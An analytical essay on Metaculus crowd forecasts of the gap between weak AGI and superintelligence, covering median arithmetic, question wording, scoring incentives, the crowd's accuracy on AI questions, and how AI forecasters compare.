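- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

The criteria have become slightly easier to meet. They used to require a minimum average score on the Hendrycks test and at least 75% in every subject, but by March 2026 the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* required only the average. That copy also stated that at least some humans can complete each test. An AI that matches the best humans at any task should therefore pass them all after at most a week's learning.

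The order could reverse in one way. A general AI has to be tested, so if nobody gives a robot the model kit, the media could agree that superintelligence had arrived while the general AI question was still open. Few forecasters are likely to have considered this.

The LessWrong post mistakenly described the gap question as covering the time between weak and general AI. Correcting the mistake makes the problem worse, because superintelligent AI is a harder milestone than general AI. The Effective Altruism Forum version is less troubling, because its ten months probably came from the oracle question, which doesn't require the AI to build a model car.

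Readers of the LessWrong post offered several explanations. One thought that Metaculus users were too few and too poorly motivated to correct such errors. Another suggested that different people answer the different questions, and that some may not know the other questions exist. By July 2026 about 1,900 people had forecast general AI and 357 had forecast the gap, so at least four-fifths of the first group did not forecast the gap. People also forget to update old forecasts.

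The discrepancy has shrunk. It was 31 months in the LessWrong post, about 21 months in June 2026 (if the gap forecast had not changed since early in the year), and ten months by late July.

### Why the medians need not add

Another explanation, from one commenter, is that the medians would not have to line up even if the same people answered all three questions and each of them was perfectly consistent. The median of a sum can be much later than the sum of the medians when the distributions have long tails on one side, as these do. A long wait for weak AGI or a long gap after it is enough to make superintelligence late.

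A rough calculation, based on the published quartiles and not made by Metaculus, shows how much this matters. Suppose weak AGI has four equally likely dates: 13 or 5 months before September 2027, or 12 or 44 months after it. The gap between weak AGI and superintelligent AI also has four equally likely lengths: 4, 16, 55 or 320 months. The table shows when superintelligent AI would arrive for each combination, in months after September 2027.

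| Weak AGI arrives | Gap of 4 | Gap of 16 | Gap of 55 | Gap of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months before | −9 | 3 | 42 | 307 |
| 5 months before | −1 | 11 | 50 | 315 |
| 12 months after | 16 | 28 | 67 | 332 |
| 44 months after | 48 | 60 | 99 | 364 |

If the length of the gap has nothing to do with the date of weak AGI, all sixteen outcomes are equally likely. Eight fall 48 months or less after September 2027 and eight fall 50 months or more after it, so the median is about 49 months, or October 2031. That is eleven months after the general AI median, so the conflict disappears. The 320 stands in for all the very long gaps, and any number above 63 would give the same median.

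The forecasts are also consistent, though only barely, at the other two dates that can be checked. The crowd gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028, and superintelligent AI arrives before then in three of the sixteen outcomes (19%). Both have a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036.

This result assumes that the start date and the gap are unrelated. If a later start always meant a longer gap, the median start date would go with the median gap, so the medians would add exactly to January 2030 again and the contradiction would return. Some link of this kind is likely, since a person who thinks AI progress is slow will tend to give both a late date and a long gap. But there are also reasons to expect the opposite link. If weak AGI comes late only because nobody has run the Atari test, AI will be far advanced by then and the gap will be short. Matching the latest starts with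 the shortest gaps gives a median of 49 months, the same as assuming no link.

So a ten-month discrepancy is not good evidence that the crowd has contradicted itself. The 31-month discrepancy in the older LessWrong post is harder to dismiss. The long tails add 21 months to the simple sum in this calculation, which would cover only about two-thirds of it. The post gave only medians, so nobody can redo the calculation for its date.

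### Whether forecasters answer the question as worded

Inferring takeoff speed from the gap also requires forecasters to answer the question as written, not a looser one about AGI. People who quote Metaculus do confuse the two. A report on climate change said that Metaculus forecasters expected AI "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked how that followed from the question's criteria. The report's author had thought that was what AGI meant. A commenter replied that it depends on how much weight forecasters give to the exact criteria versus the question's "vibe", and expected the criteria to count for quite a bit.

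The mistake in that exchange was a reader's, and forecasters may be more careful. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander was impressed by how much effort Metaculus users put into "rules-lawyering the resolution criteria". But he also noticed that the forecasts for weak AGI and general AI had moved more or less together for as long as both questions had existed. He took this to mean that they reflected AI progress in general rather than the particular tests.

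There are other signs that forecasters read the questions loosely. In 2026 the gap question's median fell just below the last known median for the oracle question, although an oracle is easier to build. On the general AI question, users can vote on the factors that would change the date. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page shows 84 votes for a Chinese war with Taiwan and 52 for strong American regulation, neither of which has much to do with the question's tests, such as assembling a model car. None of this is conclusive, because a war over Taiwan could delay the date when AI passes those tests.

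The wording of a question can greatly change people's answers when they have no settled view. In a 2016 survey that Alexander describes, AI researchers gave a median of 2061 when asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 when the question was about every occupation. Katja Grace, who organised the survey, regarded these as two ways of asking the same thing.

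The gap might even be a better measure of takeoff speed if forecasters read the question loosely. A forecaster who ignores the four tests and takes "weak AGI" to mean roughly human-level AI, and "superintelligent" to mean far beyond it, is forecasting something close to Bostrom's takeoff. The third premise would then be false, but the first two would hold. However, some users probably read the criteria closely and others don't, and Metaculus combines their answers into one distribution. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the distribution's width comes from uncertainty about AI and how much from people answering different questions.

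### Incentives on a question that may take decades

The last premise is that the crowd knows something about the answer. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed because nobody had shown that crowd forecasts have any validity over such long periods, least of all for an event with no base rate (no record of how often similar things have happened). The critic said that using them might not be very different from consulting a fortune-teller.

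Scoring usually discourages careless forecasting, but it is a weak incentive on the gap question, which may not resolve for decades. A user who notices an error also gains little by fixing it quickly. Suppose Metaculus averages each user's score over the life of the question, as its researchers did in a 2023 analysis of AI forecasts. If the question resolved in January 2030, a mistake left uncorrected for one month would affect about 1% of the score of someone who had forecast since the start.

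Habitual answers are also harder to detect on the gap question than on most long-range questions. Alexander describes "Platt's Law", the observation that people put transformative AI about thirty years away, whatever year it is. On a question about a date, this habit eventually shows because the forecast date keeps moving later. On the gap question, a user can answer "about three years" in 2022 and again in 2026, and the answer will look just as reasonable until weak AGI arrives. The median's stability between two and four years is therefore weak evidence that the crowd is right.

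Expecting a catastrophe weakens the incentive further, because forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. Their forecasts of it are therefore hard to take at face value. In July 2026 Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. In October 2025, the forecast on a question listed beside casens's was a 40% level of existential risk from AGI if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2029. The two forecasts can both be right, because existential risk includes more than extinction and the catastrophe could happen more than five years after AGI.

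The same problem could bias the gap forecast towards longer gaps. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of a gap under one year, and that in half of those cases nobody will be left to score the forecast. If the forecast is scored in every other case, it will be scored 80% of the time, and only a quarter of the scored cases will have a short gap. The forecaster would then expect the best score from entering 25%, despite believing 40%. No one knows how many Metaculus users reason this way, and most probably just enter what they believe.

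Someone replied to the fortune-teller comparison that trust is relative. They trusted their own forecasts more on subjects they had thought through, but on unfamiliar ones would choose Metaculus over a Twitter feed or a newspaper column. The critic answered that if all the sources are noise, they are all worthless. That is true, but AI forecasts don't seem to be pure noise. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander points out that almost everyone thinks AI that beats humans at everything is more likely to arrive in twenty years than in twenty seconds or twenty millennia, which is already a forecast. He also worries that people who hear "we don't know" will feel free to assume whichever answer they prefer.

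### How good the crowd has been on AI

Metaculus has done better than guessing on AI questions that have resolved. In the 2023 analysis, Metaculus researchers Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred examined 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with numerical answers. On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a squared error of 0.207, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gets 0.25. For the numerical questions, they averaged the same kind of error over every possible threshold. The community prediction got 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range.

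The gap question is numerical, so 0.096 is the more relevant result, but these averages include forecasts made shortly before the answer was known. In a separate tally on the Effective Altruism Forum, the community prediction a year before resolution scored 0.254 on yes-or-no AI questions, slightly worse than always answering 50%, though the tally covered only 13 questions. Mühlbacher and his colleagues warned that a good record across AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

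Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, was less impressed. He analysed 69 questions from a tournament with prize money, using Metaculus's own weighted forecast rather than the community prediction. On a scale where zero is no better than an even spread and higher is better, the average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread. This is better than it sounds, because Mühlbacher pointed out in a comment that even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice would beat an even spread only two times in three.

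Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate when questions were further from resolution, but he compared questions less than a year from resolution with questions about two years away. The gap question could take decades to resolve. He also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

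Since then, the usual error has been to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and subject experts underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

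Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones but were still too conservative. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were much further off on a related question. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

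Even if the crowd's dates for weak AGI and superintelligence are too late, its estimate of the gap between them may be right. A forecaster who is two years late on both still gets the gap exactly right. The crowd's estimate of the gap will be too long only if its date for superintelligence is too late by more years than its date for weak AGI. That could easily happen if AI starts to speed up AI research and forecasters don't allow for it.

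Forecasters have also predicted AI's wider effects better than its test scores. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The gap ends only when AI can match people at physical work too, which may depend more on factories than on benchmarks. It may also depend on politics, and Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with excellent records on AI capabilities have mostly been wrong about politics and culture. The forecasting record is a reason to expect the intellectual part of the gap to be somewhat shorter than the crowd thinks, but it is little help in predicting the rest.

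### Whether an AI forecaster would do better

AI systems now offer an alternative to the crowd. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best of them probably matched elite human forecasters on its benchmark of ordinary questions. The gap question differs from those because it asks how long something will take after an event that hasn't happened. A forecaster has to imagine the world in which weak AGI arrives and then predict from there.

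*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions (those with an "if") than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they and the top human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

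*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests both "if" questions and long-range forecasts without waiting for real events. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. An AI reads a report on a game at turn 60 and makes predictions, and the researchers play on to find the answers. They can also go back, change one thing and play the game again.

One pilot study switched a civilisation's government to a republic in a game and told the forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about the change. The model's squared error rose from 0.169 to 0.360, much worse than answering 50% every time. With a dummy condition that changed nothing, the error was 0.165, so the "if" wording alone did not cause the rise. The study was small, newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.5, and a game is much simpler than the world.

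The results on long-range forecasts are more worrying for a question like this one. Across nine models, the error on numerical questions was almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues also cite an analysis of forecasts of how much money each civilisation would have. For the forecasts furthest ahead, about half the outcomes fell below the model's 10th percentile. If AI forecasters are similarly overconfident about superintelligence, they might well give a much narrower range than the crowd's 8 to 117 months, but that would not be a reason to prefer their answer.
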